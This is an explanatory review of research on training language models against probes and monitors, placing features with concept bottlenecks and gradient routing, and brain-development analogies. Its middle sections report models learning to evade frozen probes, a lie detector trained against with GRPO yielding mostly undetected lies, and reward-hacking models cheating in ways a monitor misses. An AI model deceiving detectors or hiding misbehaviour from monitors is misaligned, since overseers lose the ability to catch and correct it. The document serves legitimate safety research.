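In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz (2025) tested using probe readings both as preference labels and as a loss. They had Gemma 3 1B, without safety training, reply to toxic online comments. A separate text classifier judged which replies were toxic, and they fitted linear probes to predict the classifier's judgements from Gemma's activations.

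In one experiment, the model wrote five replies to each comment. Either the classifier or the probes chose the least and most toxic reply, and the model trained on these pairs with DPO. In the other, the researchers fine-tuned the model to predict the toxic comments themselves, as a developer might when training on unfiltered text. They added a frozen probe's estimate of toxicity, p(h), to the usual loss:

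L = L_text + p(h).

The table shows the share of toxic replies after training and the AUROC of three sets of probes: those used in training, those held out, and new ones fitted afterwards. Before training, 22% to 23% of replies were toxic.

| Training | Toxic replies | Training probes | Held-out probes | New probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, labels from text classifier | 11% | – | 0.866 | 0.770 |
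| DPO, labels from one probe | 14% | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| DPO, labels from ten probes | 15% | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |
| Fine-tuning, no probe | 38% | 0.974 | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| Fine-tuning, one probe in the loss | 35% | 0.942 | 0.947 | 0.973 |
| Fine-tuning, ten probes in the loss | 35% | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.957 |

With DPO, toxicity was easier to detect after training on the probes' labels than after training on the classifier's. This is surprising because the classifier's labels did not involve the activations. Wehner and Fritz suggest that a model trained on a probe's preferences has to keep the features that distinguish the preferred replies.

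The evidence for this is weak. The experiments used only one random seed per condition and measured toxicity on 100 prompts, so the gap between 11% and 14% is three replies, as is the gap between 38% and 35% in the fine-tuning experiment.

Adding one probe to the loss lowered that probe's AUROC from 0.974 to 0.942, but a new probe scored 0.973. So the model still represented toxicity about as clearly as before, though perhaps in a slightly different direction. Wehner and Fritz think that training also lowered the scores of both toxic and harmless text. If so, the alarm threshold would need resetting, as it would after an ordinary update.

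### Frozen and updated probes

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* tests a stronger use of the loss, in which probe scores are the only signal for the behaviour that the researchers want to change. The model writes answers, and each token in them adds a hinge loss of

max(0, 1 + z).

A token that scores 0.4 adds 1.4 to the training loss, while one that scores −1.2 adds nothing. A token at −0.5 still adds 0.5, even though the probe already counts it as harmless, because the loss includes a safety margin of 1. The researchers also added a KL penalty, which grows as the model's word probabilities on ordinary requests move away from the original model's.

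Whenever the hinge loss is above zero, its gradient with respect to the activation is w, whatever the text. Training can therefore bring the loss on a frozen probe to zero without improving the model's behaviour. Suppose harmful text scores 1.2 and harmless text −0.8. If training lowers every score by 2.5, the scores become −1.3 and −3.3, and the loss is zero for both. The scores are still as far apart as before, and the model may write as much harmful text as it did before training.

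The researchers compared frozen probes with probes they updated after every change to the model. To update a probe, they ran the original labelled texts through the changed model and continued fitting the probe from its current weights. They tested both kinds of probe on versions of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B that lacked effective safeguards against harmful requests.

With frozen probes, the loss fell to zero but harmfulness stayed above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. The probe's average scores for harmful and harmless text both fell until it no longer flagged the harmful text. Training with updated probes reduced harmfulness substantially, with little loss of general ability. Fitting a new probe from scratch after each change worked about as well.

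However, the models trained with updated probes explicitly refused at most 1% of harmful requests. Their other responses often changed the subject, contained nothing usable or became garbled. The loss penalises unwanted activations but doesn't specify a good answer.

In the honesty experiment, the researchers trained Qwen3-14B and tested whether it contradicted its own stated beliefs under pressure. Its honesty score rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with one updated linear probe, and to 0.75 with a set of linear probes, any of which could flag a lie. The answers stayed coherent. The gains are probably somewhat overstated, because the researchers chose the best checkpoints using the same 100 questions that produced these scores.

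Harmfulness and honesty both remained detectable after training. For harmfulness, new linear probes scored an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.90 in models trained with updated probes, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 in the original models. For honesty, they scored 0.98 to 0.99, compared with 0.99 before training. Detection was much weaker on the pressure questions themselves, with scores of 0.73 before training and 0.69 to 0.72 after it. Harmfulness also remained detectable in the models trained on frozen probes, so those probes failed even though the information was still present in the models.

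The updated harmfulness probes turned by as much as 90° during training, while the directions in Tsatsos's chat and distilled models turned by at most about 35°. Part of the larger turn may come from fitting the probes. When Wehner and Fritz fitted ten toxicity probes to different samples from the same model, the average cosine between them was 0.25, or an angle of about 76°. Refitting on the same texts should produce less variation, so some of the turn probably reflects a change in the model.

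### When training produces honesty or evasion

Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, studied the effect of using a lie detector only to help label training data. They generated about 65,000 examples, each with a truthful and a deceptive answer, and used 5% of them to fit the detector, a linear probe on Llama 3.1 8B. They labelled the rest by simulating human raters who prefer a lie to the truth unless the detector flags it. A truthful answer scored 1, an undetected lie 2, and a detected lie −1.

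They trained the model on these labels in two ways. DPO used the fixed pairs of answers. In GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, the model wrote groups of its own answers. A separate reward model, fitted to the labels, gave each answer a reward, and GRPO compared the rewards within each group. The table gives three of the results.

| Training method | Lies caught when labelling | Deceptive answers after training |
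|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

With GRPO, the share of answers in which the trained model lied jumped to more than 85% when the detector caught less than about three quarters of lies. With DPO, deception rose gradually and stayed below 25% for realistic detectors.

The rewards alone don't explain why GRPO led to so much lying. If the detector catches a share p of lies, lying indiscriminately earns an average of

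2(1 − p) − p = 2 − 3p.

The expected reward for lying is more than the 1 for a truthful answer only when p is below one third. Cundy and Gleave confirmed that lying was also rewarded more than honesty at much higher values of p, because the trained models mostly told lies that the detector missed. DPO gives the model less opportunity to learn to tell such lies, because the model never tries out its own answers during training.

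With a detector that caught about 70% of lies, a strong KL penalty brought deception close to zero, while a weak one led to undetected lies in about 90% of answers. But a strong penalty may be impractical for the most capable models, since developers of reasoning models have been using weaker ones.

The GRPO model trained with the weaker detector only partly evaded it. Many of the model's lies scored below the alarm threshold but well above truthful answers, so a lower threshold would have caught them but also raised more false alarms. Cundy and Gleave recommend detectors that catch over 90% of lies, methods that limit exploration, a strong KL penalty and a separate monitor kept out of training.

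In *The Obfuscation Atlas* (2026), Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues used probe scores to penalise deception in the reward. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* concludes from this work and Cundy and Gleave's that training on a probe can lead a model to behave better or to evade detection, depending on the detector's quality, the training algorithm and the strength of regularisation.

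### The case against training on interpretability signals

Some writers on AI safety argue that developers should not train on such signals at all. Byrnes (2026) quotes two of them in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2022 that optimising against a detector of unaligned thoughts partly favours unaligned thoughts that are harder to detect. In 2025 Zvi Mowshowitz called training on interpretability tools "the Most Forbidden Technique". He wants developers to train only on a model's final outputs, because they need the tools to discover when the model is misbehaving, and a tool may stop working if they train on its readings.

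One reply is that training on outputs carries a similar risk, because a model can learn to give answers that look good to a rater without behaving well otherwise. Another is that the damage to monitoring may be small or repairable. New probes still worked after training in the experiments with updated probes, which supports this second reply.

But those experiments used only 50 updates for harmfulness and 30 for honesty, on models with at most 14 billion weights, and the researchers leave open what stronger optimisation would do. They also had labelled examples for fitting and checking new probes, which a developer would not have for deception that nobody has yet recognised.

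Tests on more tasks would help. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, a 2026 conference paper, provides three training tasks (coding, medical chat and writing biographies) in which a small language model learns to exploit flaws in its reward. Researchers can use them to compare ways of penalising this behaviour with a monitor.

Byrnes agrees with Yudkowsky and Mowshowitz about straightforward training of language models, but he describes a design that avoids the most obvious failure. One part of the system learns beliefs by predicting what will happen. Another learns how desirable each plan is, roughly as a linear function of those beliefs. A probe reads the beliefs and affects the reward, but the reward updates only the second part, so its gradients don't directly make the beliefs harder to read. Byrnes thinks human compassion works somewhat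 like this, with an innate reward that responds to beliefs about a friend's suffering.

He later added that if the system happens to try a deceptive plan that does not set off the probe, the reward will still make the system more likely to repeat that plan. The frozen copy used by Prasad and colleagues likewise prevents the reward from changing the activations that the probe reads, but the model can still learn to write text that the probe scores wrongly.

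### A misaimed probe and a moving feature

These experiments involve two different failures. In one, the probe measures something that only partly overlaps with the intended property from the start. The model can then score well while misbehaving, even if none of its features change. Cundy and Gleave's detector failed in this way, missing the trained models' lies even though it read the original Llama's activations.

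A probe may instead start out accurate but stop detecting the feature because training on its scores shifts the model's activations. The frozen harmfulness probes failed this way.

To distinguish the two, a developer can collect bad outputs from the trained model and run them through both the trained model and the original. The original probe's scores then indicate the likely cause.

| Score on the original model | Score on the trained model | Likely cause |
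|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | The probe never detected this kind of output |
| High | Low | Training moved the activations |

If training changed the activations, the developer can refit the probe on the old labelled texts or apply it to a frozen copy of the model. Neither helps if the probe tracks the wrong property. To correct that, the developer needs labelled examples of the outputs the probe missed. Such examples are hardest to get for lies that also fool the labellers.

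## Making a feature form at a chosen place

Developers can choose a place for a feature before training and train the network so that the feature forms there. If unit 1 became the tree unit in every seed, the fixed readout "signal a tree whenever unit 1 exceeds 1" would work without a search through each trained network. Ordinary training treats all the units in a hidden layer alike, so developers have to add something that distinguishes one unit from the others.

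### Concept bottleneck models

In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) used labels to set which concept each unit in one layer was trained to represent. That layer has exactly one unit per named concept, and the later layers receive only its output. To identify a bird, for example, the first part of the network turns a photograph into 112 numbers for attributes such as wing colour, and the second part predicts the species from those numbers.

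Let gⱼ(x) be the value of unit j for input x, cⱼ the label for concept j, f the later layers and y the correct answer. The joint version of the method minimises

L = L_task(f(g(x)), y) + λ Σⱼ L_concept(gⱼ(x), cⱼ),

where λ sets how much the concept labels count. Swapping two units along with their weights leaves the first term unchanged but not the second. Suppose concept 1 is "tree" and concept 2 is "car", so the labels for a picture of a tree are (1, 0). A network whose units output (1, 0) has no concept error, while its swapped copy outputs (0, 1) and has a squared error of 2. Training therefore pushes the tree feature into unit 1 from any starting weights. The labels also fix the feature's sign and scale, so a threshold of 0.5 makes sense in every seed.

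In the bird models, the named units, which were chosen before training, got 3.1% to 3.4% of attributes wrong on average, and two standard deviations across seeds were at most 0.2 percentage points. Linear probes fitted to ordinary networks after training were less accurate, with 9.3% wrong.

The effect on accuracy depended on the task. The joint version got 19.9% of species wrong, compared with 17.5% for an ordinary network. On knee x-rays, where the concepts were ten clinical signs such as bone spurs, the joint version predicted the severity of arthritis slightly better than an ordinary network.

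### Extra information in a named unit

A unit can predict its concept accurately and still carry other information, a problem known as leakage. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model that encodes the name of a basketball team in its "young" unit, because this helps it predict that the person is male.

Suppose a tree unit outputs 0.95 for a tree with a bird in it and 0.85 for a tree without one. Both values are above the threshold of 0.5, so the unit still detects both trees. But its value also carries information about the bird that later layers can use, and a reward proportional to that value would be higher for trees with birds. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) warns that, because of leakage, people cannot read such a value as the probability that the concept is present.

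*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines leakage about the task as

I(Ĉⱼ; Y) > I(Cⱼ; Y),

where I measures how much one quantity reveals about another, Ĉⱼ is the unit's value, Cⱼ the true concept and Y the correct answer. It also describes models with a side channel, which lets the later layers use information from outside the named units. In such a model, a monitor on the tree unit could miss a second tree feature that affects the output through the side channel.

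Leakage scores can be misleading for the same reason. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared four designs on one seed, and the design with almost no leakage predicted the answer from the image instead of from its concepts.

One remedy is to train the later layers on the true concept labels, so that they never learn to use the extra information. Koh's group also tried this, and their model had a 24.0% error rate in identifying species. Another remedy, proposed in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), is to train the model to predict each unit's value from its concept alone, which discourages the unit from carrying other information.

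A named unit may also detect the wrong thing. Margeloiu (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, reported that the learned concepts did not correspond to anything meaningful in the input. This could happen with Koh's bird labels, because every bird of a species has the same attributes, so a network could get the wing colour right by recognising the beak.

### One training step of gradient routing

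Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) introduced gradient routing in *Gradient Routing*. The method controls which weights each example can change, rather than forcing the whole computation through named units. Turner, who posed the problem of the tree-counting reward, is one of its inventors, and he uses trees as the example in a talk also called *Gradient Routing*. A training step works as follows.

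1. Run a text through the network as usual, with every unit taking part, and compute the loss.
2. Work backwards through the layers to find how each unit's activation affected the loss. This is the gradient.
3. If the text is about trees, multiply the gradient by a mask that is 1 for the chosen units and 0 for the other units in the layer. Otherwise, leave it unchanged.
4. Update the weights with the resulting gradient.

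In code, the layer's output h becomes

m · h + (1 − m) · stop(h),

where m is the mask and stop(h) has the same value as h but blocks the gradient. The sum equals h, so the mask affects what the network learns from the example but not its output at that step.

Suppose a network's output is the sum of two units, both units start at 0 for a picture of a tree, and the correct output is 4. Ordinary training raises both units equally and ends at (2, 2). With the mask (1, 0), only the first unit can change, so training ends at (4, 0). Both networks give the correct output, but the network trained with the mask has its tree feature entirely in the first unit.

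Cloud and colleagues tested this on a network that compresses handwritten digits into 32 numbers and redraws them. They routed the digits 0–4 to the first 16 numbers and 5–9 to the last 16, and penalized large activations. A new decoder given only the last 16 numbers could redraw 5–9 but produced nearly the same image for all of 0–4. The results barely varied over 20 runs.

They also trained a language model with 303 million weights so that, wherever the next word was "California", training updated the middle layers only through the first coordinate of the residual stream. After training, the output direction for "California" was closer to that coordinate than any other word's, and adding a number to the coordinate made the model write about California.

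However, the mask does not determine the coordinate's sign. The rule "California if the coordinate is positive" would therefore be reversed in half of all seeds, as would other fixed linear readouts of the stream. A designer could avoid this by routing to a hidden ReLU unit, whose output is never negative.

### Routing with missing labels

Gradient routing can work even when many examples have no label. Cloud and colleagues trained small models on children's stories and routed those containing "tree", "forest" or "woodland" to extra neurons, which they later deleted. When only some of these stories were labelled, deleting the neurons reduced the model's ability to predict such stories more than leaving the labelled ones out of training did. But the model also became worse at predicting other stories, in proportion to how much text the researchers had routed.

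The proposed explanation is called absorption. Once training on labelled stories has formed a tree feature in the chosen neurons, those neurons also help predict unlabelled stories about trees. This reduces the remaining error, so training puts less pressure on the rest of the network to learn a separate tree feature.

In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) measured how well this works on a 64-million-weight model trained on stories in English and Spanish. They reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 2,048 hidden units in each block for Spanish.

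| Text | Units reserved for Spanish | Weights that change |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled Spanish | On | Only the reserved ones |
| Labelled English | Off | Only the others |
| Unlabelled | On | All |

In one test, 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, had no label. After the researchers deleted the reserved units, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 Spanish tokens. The remaining weights had learned the equivalent of less than 1% of the unlabelled text. This share stayed between 0.5% and 2% with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled, and it was lower in larger models, though the largest model was still small.

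Shilov and colleagues routed biology articles in a model of 254 million weights trained on Wikipedia. The model's loss on other topics was as high as if it had received about 5% less training.

In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) gave each of several subjects, including virology and nuclear physics, its own removable module. They trained models with 50 million to 5 billion weights, using three seeds for those below 2 billion. With half of the training data unlabelled, removing the modules left a model that predicted text on the removed subjects as well as an ordinary model does after 60% of its training. A model trained without the labelled texts did as well as an ordinary model does after 85%. The researchers do not know whether later training, for example as a chatbot, would preserve the separation.

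Gradient routing can also confine a behaviour to chosen weights. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a monitor flagged some of a model's attempts to cheat on its task but always missed others. Penalising the flagged attempts taught the model to cheat in ways that the monitor missed. When the flagged attempts could update only a removable set of weights, deleting those weights nearly eliminated both the cheating that the monitor could flag and the cheating that it missed.

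Moving knowledge after pretraining seems harder. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) moves hazardous knowledge into newly added modules, but the method also needs an unlearning step to remove what remains in the original weights.

### Reading a routed region

Most of these experiments delete the chosen region, which shows that the model depends on it for the concept. For monitoring, the region must also be active when the concept is present and quiet when it is absent. Cloud and colleagues suggest using strong activation as an alarm, but their results give reason for caution. In a model with 700 million weights, they routed 20 words related to virology to a set of hidden units. Deleting the units raised the loss by 1.69 on virology texts and by 1.94 on ordinary text, so the model also relied on them for much besides virology. Brief retraining repaired most of the damage to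 ordinary text, but a monitor would have to read the units as they were before deletion and retraining.

To test a fixed readout, researchers could train networks from several seeds with the same masks and use the overall size of the region's activation as the alarm, since it does not depend on how the units within the region are ordered. They could set the threshold on one network, then measure missed cases and false alarms on the others. If ordinary text often triggered the alarm, they could add a penalty on the region's activity for that text.

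### Topographic networks

A topographic network gives every unit a position on an imaginary sheet and trains neighbouring units to respond alike. Neuroscientists use such networks to study why neurons with similar responses cluster together in the brain. Margalit, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *A Unifying Framework for Functional Organization*, trained image networks with the loss

L = L_task + Σₗ αₗ SLₗ,

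where SLₗ is a penalty for layer l that falls as nearby units become more correlated than distant ones, and αₗ sets its weight. The networks formed patches for categories such as faces. A linear classifier on their activations identified 43.9% of images correctly, compared with 48.5% without the penalty.

This penalty depends only on distances between units. On a square sheet, rotating the map by a quarter turn or reflecting it changes none of these distances. If every unit can receive information from the whole image, a face patch in one corner is therefore no better than one in any other corner.

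Blauch, Behrmann and Plaut (2025), in *Retinotopic scaffolding of high-level vision*, tested directly whether patches form in the same place. They trained eight networks to recognise faces, objects and scenes, with a different seed for the starting weights and image order of each. Their penalty made long connections costly:

L_wire = Σᵢⱼ Dᵢⱼ² Wᵢⱼ² / (1 + Wᵢⱼ²),

where Dᵢⱼ is the distance between two units and Wᵢⱼ is the weight connecting them. They applied it within the topographic layers and also to connections from an earlier layer, whose units have fixed positions according to the part of the image they see. Scenes usually filled more of the image than faces did, so they made more use of its edges.

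In all eight networks, face units formed near the inputs from the centre of the image and scene units formed near the inputs from its edges. When the researchers removed the penalty on connections from the earlier layer, patches still formed, but their positions varied between seeds. A fixed readout of one strip of the sheet would therefore probably distinguish faces from scenes in the networks with the penalty but not in those without it. One could check this by choosing the strip from four networks and testing it on the other four.

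Other studies suggest that similar patches need not have the same positions. In *First Steps in Using Topographic Deep Artificial Neural Network Models* (2023), Jozwik, Lee and colleagues found face patches in all ten networks, but they used hyperalignment to compare the networks. In *End-to-end topographic networks as models of cortical map formation* (Lu, Doerig and colleagues, 2025), the most varied edge detectors formed where the images contained the most useful information, and they moved when the researchers shifted the images. The positions of category patches in the last layer were not tied to positions in the image.

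*TopoLM* (2024) shows that the same approach produces clusters in language models. *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (2026) trained a model of text, images and sound on the same data with and without a spatial penalty, and only the version with the penalty formed large clusters. But text has no equivalent of the centre and edges of an image, so a designer would need another landmark to determine where the clusters form.

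### Labels, performance and unnamed concepts

| Method | Labels used to place features | Example of the cost | Fixed readout across seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept bottleneck | Every named concept, for every training example | 19.9% of bird species wrong instead of 17.5% | Works for the named concepts |
| Gradient routing | Some examples of each concept | About 5% of training compute in the Wikipedia model | Location known, but accuracy as an alarm still to be tested |
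| Topographic network | None | 43.9% accuracy instead of 48.5% | Probably works for broad categories if fixed inputs anchor the map |

Copying another network's internal states can also put features in chosen coordinates, but it requires a network that has already learned them.

None of these methods gives a known location to a concept that nobody thought of beforehand. A concept bottleneck has no unit for it, so the network either lacks the concept or leaks information about it through other units. With gradient routing, the concept can form elsewhere in the network, and researchers have to search for it. Topographic networks can form patches for unnamed concepts, but researchers still have to find out what each patch responds to.

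Absorption helps with concepts close to a named one, but it also makes an alarm less specific. The words most closely aligned with the California coordinate, after "California" itself, included "Oregon", "Colorado" and "Texas", so an alarm for California might also respond to those states.

Turner's designers could place a tree feature by labelling pictures of trees before the AI exists. Planned deception is harder to place, because the model makes no plans of its own until it has learned a great deal. Routing texts about deception might localise the model's knowledge of the subject while its own deceptive plans use other weights. Ward and colleagues' method addresses this more directly, since a monitor labels the model's own behaviour during training, but the monitor must already be able to recognise some of the deception.

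## Where the comparison with individual brains breaks down

Turner compared the genome to a designer who must build a reader for a concept before anything has learned it. Unlike networks, brains have physical landmarks and starting connections shaped by evolution, which help with this task. But the task is also harder in brains because people vary in more ways than copies of a network do, and genes cannot respond to what a particular brain has learned.

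### Sources of variation

A seed changes only a network's random choices, but people also differ in their genes, anatomy and experience. *Cortical field maps across human sensory cortex* reports that the genes for smell receptors vary by about 30% between people, so the same odour may activate a different set of receptors in each person. By contrast, networks that differ only in seed all receive a given pixel at the same input.

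Identical twins are a closer parallel to two networks of the same design trained from different seeds, because they share their genes and usually much of their upbringing. *Inferring the heritability of large-scale functional networks* used repeated scans to measure which brain regions tend to be active together. On average, two scans of the same person were notably more alike than scans of two identical twins. This comparison cannot separate the effects of chance events in development from those of different experiences, and it does not show where either twin's brain represents a particular concept.

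Fruit flies may offer the closest natural counterpart to a random seed. Even genetically identical flies have different connections in a brain structure that learns to associate smells with outcomes, as Steven Byrnes discusses in *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, part of his series *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety*.

This variation makes it harder to locate a particular feature in a brain. A circuit specified by genes has to work despite differences in other genes, the senses and experience, and despite chance events in development.

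### Physical layout

Neurons have physical locations, unlike units in an ordinary hidden layer, and long connections between them take up space and energy. Development also fixes in advance where signals from the eyes, ears and skin arrive. These constraints make it easier to predict roughly where a feature will form, as similar constraints did in Blauch and colleagues' topographic networks.

But even if faces activate the same patch of cortex in everyone, we can't tell from the patch's location which neurons in a particular person's patch will respond to their mother.

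An odour may not have even a rough location within the olfactory cortex. Each odour activates a scattered set of neurons there, and the incoming connections appear random. According to *Development and Organization of the Evolutionarily Conserved Three-Layered Olfactory Cortex*, this suggests that animals learn the codes for odours from experience.

Learning can still make a readout work for more than one source of input. In *Bilateral Alignment of Receptive Fields in the Olfactory Cortex*, researchers delivered odours to each nostril of a mouse separately. A decoder fitted to responses from one nostril also worked very well for the other. Hebbian learning, which strengthens connections between neurons that are active together, could explain this, but purely random connections could not. Because both nostrils activated the same neurons, the result does not show that the decoder would work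 in another mouse.

### How much wiring a genome can specify

*Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024) compares the information in a genome with the information needed to describe a brain's connections. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, so a table of which neurons connect to which needs about 302², or 90,000, bits. The worm's genome holds up to about 200 million bits, more than enough for the table.

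The human genome holds about 10⁹ bits. The cortex has about 10¹⁰ neurons, and listing their connections would take at least 10¹⁵ bits. For example, if each neuron has 3,000 connections, and identifying one of 10¹⁰ neurons takes 33 bits, the total is about 10¹⁵. The genome is 100,000 to a million times too small to hold this list, so it must instead encode rules, such as connecting each neuron to its nearest neighbours. Shuvaev and colleagues call this limit the genomic bottleneck.

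The genome's limited space does not rule out a fixed readout for a single concept. If every neuron had a permanent address, identifying one would take only 33 bits, and the genome would have room for millions of such addresses. But which neurons will represent a concept may not be determined until the brain learns it.

### Evolved starting weights

A compact set of rules can also produce a network that works before any training. Shuvaev and colleagues gave each neuron in a network a binary label. A much smaller "genomic" network took the labels of two neurons and produced the strength of the connection between them. The researchers repeated three steps:

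1. Train the large network briefly on its task.
2. Train the genomic network to predict the large network's new weights.
3. Replace those weights with the predictions.

The large network had about 600,000 weights and learned to recognise handwritten digits. A genomic network with about 2,000 parameters generated its starting weights, which gave it 94% accuracy before further training, compared with 98% after ordinary training. With 1,038-fold compression, its starting accuracy was 79%. Shuffling the generated weights reduced accuracy to the chance level of 10%, so accuracy depended on the arrangement of the weights as well as their distribution.

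All large networks built from the same genomic network would start with identical weights, so a fixed readout could find their digit features before training. Those features might also stay roughly in place as the networks learned more, as features apparently did in the classifiers that Neyshabur's group initialized with a trained network's weights.

An evolved starting state can therefore make a feature easier to identify, provided that some version of the feature exists before learning. This experiment is weaker evidence about concepts that are new to a species. With starting weights compressed for digits, the network learned to recognise clothes slightly more slowly than with random weights. Compression did help with new tasks when the original problem was more complex, but the human cortex would need far greater compression than the digit network.

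Evolution could also make brains learn faster without giving them a finished skill. In one simulation, networks learned to link things such as a canary to attributes such as flying. Selection favoured networks that did well after brief training, but their offspring inherited slightly altered copies of the parents' initial weights.

After 4,000 generations of simulated evolution, the networks learned the task in 148 passes through the data, down from 1,597, even though their starting weights were no better at it than random ones before training. An inherited mechanism for reading features would also need those features to form in the same places each time, which the simulation did not test.

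### Whether the cortex learns from scratch

The benefit of an evolved starting point depends on how much the cortex represents before it learns. Byrnes proposes that the cortex, striatum and cerebellum, which make up most of the brain, start with no useful content and learn all their content during a person's life. Their learning rules, large-scale connections and learning rates can still be innate. The hypothalamus and brainstem, by contrast, contain circuits that work from birth.

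One of his arguments is that areas of the cortex look broadly similar but do very different jobs, such as vision and language, which makes sense if similar learning rules receive different inputs. He also argues that some connections are random at a small scale. The cerebellum has about 50 billion tiny neurons called granule cells, and he doubts that a genome of less than a gigabyte could specify each one's exact connections. Circuits that receive signals from randomly connected neurons have to learn what those signals mean.

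Byrnes expects many researchers to disagree. Evolutionary psychologists such as Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker argue that the mind has specialised innate modules. Others describe evolution as a kind of pretraining that gives the cortex useful abilities from the start. Byrnes also criticises a 2019 paper by Anthony Zador, who also worked on the genomic bottleneck study, for discussing innate and learned abilities without considering that the cortex and brainstem might differ greatly in how much of their ability is innate.

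Studies of newborns have not settled the question. Infants prefer face-like patterns of dots to upside-down ones very early in life, but *Free viewing biases for complex scenes in preschoolers and adults* describes a long-running debate over whether innate mechanisms make people pay attention to faces. Even if they do, those mechanisms could be in the brainstem, which would fit Byrnes's view.

Discussing *The short-term predictor*, another part of the series, Byrnes argues that partly innate starting weights would make little difference, because genes still could not reliably determine what a particular neuron would come to represent. Evidence from networks suggests that this depends on the feature. For example, Tsatsos's frozen probes for unsafe requests still worked after further training. If the cortex starts with a rough feature for faces, that feature might also stay close to where it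 began, but a concept such as debt probably has no innate version.

### Access to what the brain has learned

Engineers can record every activation in a network, label as many examples as they can afford, copy the model, and refit a probe whenever it fails. Neuroscientists have less access to a brain, but they can still fit a decoder to a person's responses after that person has learned a concept. A decoder specified by genes can't be fitted this way, because the genes are set before the person exists.

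Natural selection tests inherited circuits over many generations, but an animal's survival and reproduction provide very little information about which neurons a circuit should have read. With such limited access to the brain, specifying the right neurons in a genome is much harder than finding them as an engineer. The genome does have one advantage, however: it can encode a circuit that reads other neurons from inside the brain and keeps learning.

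### Turner's three possibilities

Turner argues that at least one of the following must be true:

1. The problem of locating learned concepts can be solved, and the genome has solved it.
2. The genome solves it in a way that AI designers cannot copy.
3. The genome cannot directly address most of the thoughts and concepts that matter to people.

He believes the genome lacks this access. He thinks AI designers could learn a great deal whether the genome has solved the problem or produces human values without solving it.

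One reader replied that genes might have access to some concepts, such as family or status, through rough proxies, but not to most others. Another reader described how such a proxy could work. An innate detector would respond to a simple cue that usually accompanies the concept early in life, and its signal would train a circuit that later takes over. The standard example is young birds imprinting on a parent.

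Turner answered that imprinting starts from sights and sounds, which he had already agreed genes can access. He could not think of a simple signal that would reliably accompany the thought that someone is cheating. This is a strong objection for abstract concepts, but part of the disagreement is about what counts as direct access. If a simple signal stands in for a concept, the brain can develop a circuit that detects the concept without genes ever specifying where it is.

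The signal could also work purely as a reward, in which case the brain might learn the concept because it helps to earn the reward, without connecting it to any innate circuit. Innate circuits can respond to the concept only if the signal trains a detector whose output reaches them.

Another objection is that circuits for fear, hunger and other bodily states existed long before the cortex took its present form. If the cortex learns partly by predicting these states, thinking about an armed attacker could trigger fear even though the genome doesn't specify where the brain represents that thought. Turner agreed that his essay should have discussed these older circuits, but he asked for evidence that they give the genome access to abstract concepts.

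### Innate signals that train learned detectors

Byrnes explains in more detail how such access might arise. In *Two subsystems*, he discusses a circuit that makes mice run from an expanding dark shape overhead, which is often an approaching bird. Like Turner, he argues that genes could not connect this circuit to the right neurons in the visual cortex, so the brainstem needs its own simple visual system.

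That system can also train detectors for learned concepts. Byrnes proposes circuits that receive activity from the cortex and learn to predict a signal from the brainstem. In the simplest version, if h is the learned activity, w the predictor's weights and s the innate signal, each experience changes the weights by

Δw = η(s − w · h)h,

where η is the learning rate. The same rule can fit a linear probe, with s as the label.

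Suppose the innate signal is 1 when a tree is present. In the earlier two-unit example, a tree produces the activation (3, 0) in network A and (0, 3) in network B. If the weights start at zero and η is 0.1, training on one tree changes them to (0.3, 0) in A and (0, 0.3) in B. Each predictor then gives 0.9 for the next tree and 0 for a car. The same inherited rule works in both networks without specifying which unit responds to trees.

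*Symbol grounding & human social instincts* applies this idea to goslings, which learn to follow their mother soon after hatching.

1. Between about 13 and 16 hours after hatching, a crude visual detector in the gosling's brain responds to objects that look roughly like a mother.
2. Its signal trains a predictor to give a high score to whatever the gosling is seeing at that moment.
3. When this period ends, the predictor stops learning.
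4. The predictor sends its score along an innate connection, and other circuits reward the gosling for staying near and looking at the object that scores highly.

The detector is so crude that goslings can imprint on boots or boxes. Byrnes finds this account plausible but says he has not read enough imprinting research to know whether it is correct.

*Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026) extends the idea to thoughts about things that are not present. A brainstem circuit that responds to scuttling spiders can train a predictor, which then also responds when someone hears that a spider is behind them. The brainstem draws attention to the spider and lets the predictor learn only while the person is attending to what they see, which keeps the predictor from associating the alarm with an unrelated daydream. This resembles gradient routing because a signal controls which experiences can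 change which connections.

Several simple signals together might help a brain learn more abstract concepts. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* describes a 2012 model by Ullman, Harari and Dorfman in which an infant starts with a detector for one object making another move. The infant uses it to learn what hands look like, then learns to recognise the direction of someone's gaze by assuming that people look at what their hands are doing. A crude signal can therefore train a detector for something more subtle, but gaze direction is still visible in a way that cheating often is not.

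Byrnes suggests that the brain gets information about other people's feelings from a different source. A predictor that has learned to make someone cringe before a blow to the stomach may respond weakly when that person sees someone else being punched, because thoughts of the two events share some neural activity. An innate circuit could treat this weak response as a sign of what the other person feels. Byrnes is very confident about innate detectors and the predictors they train, but he calls his specific accounts of social instincts speculative.

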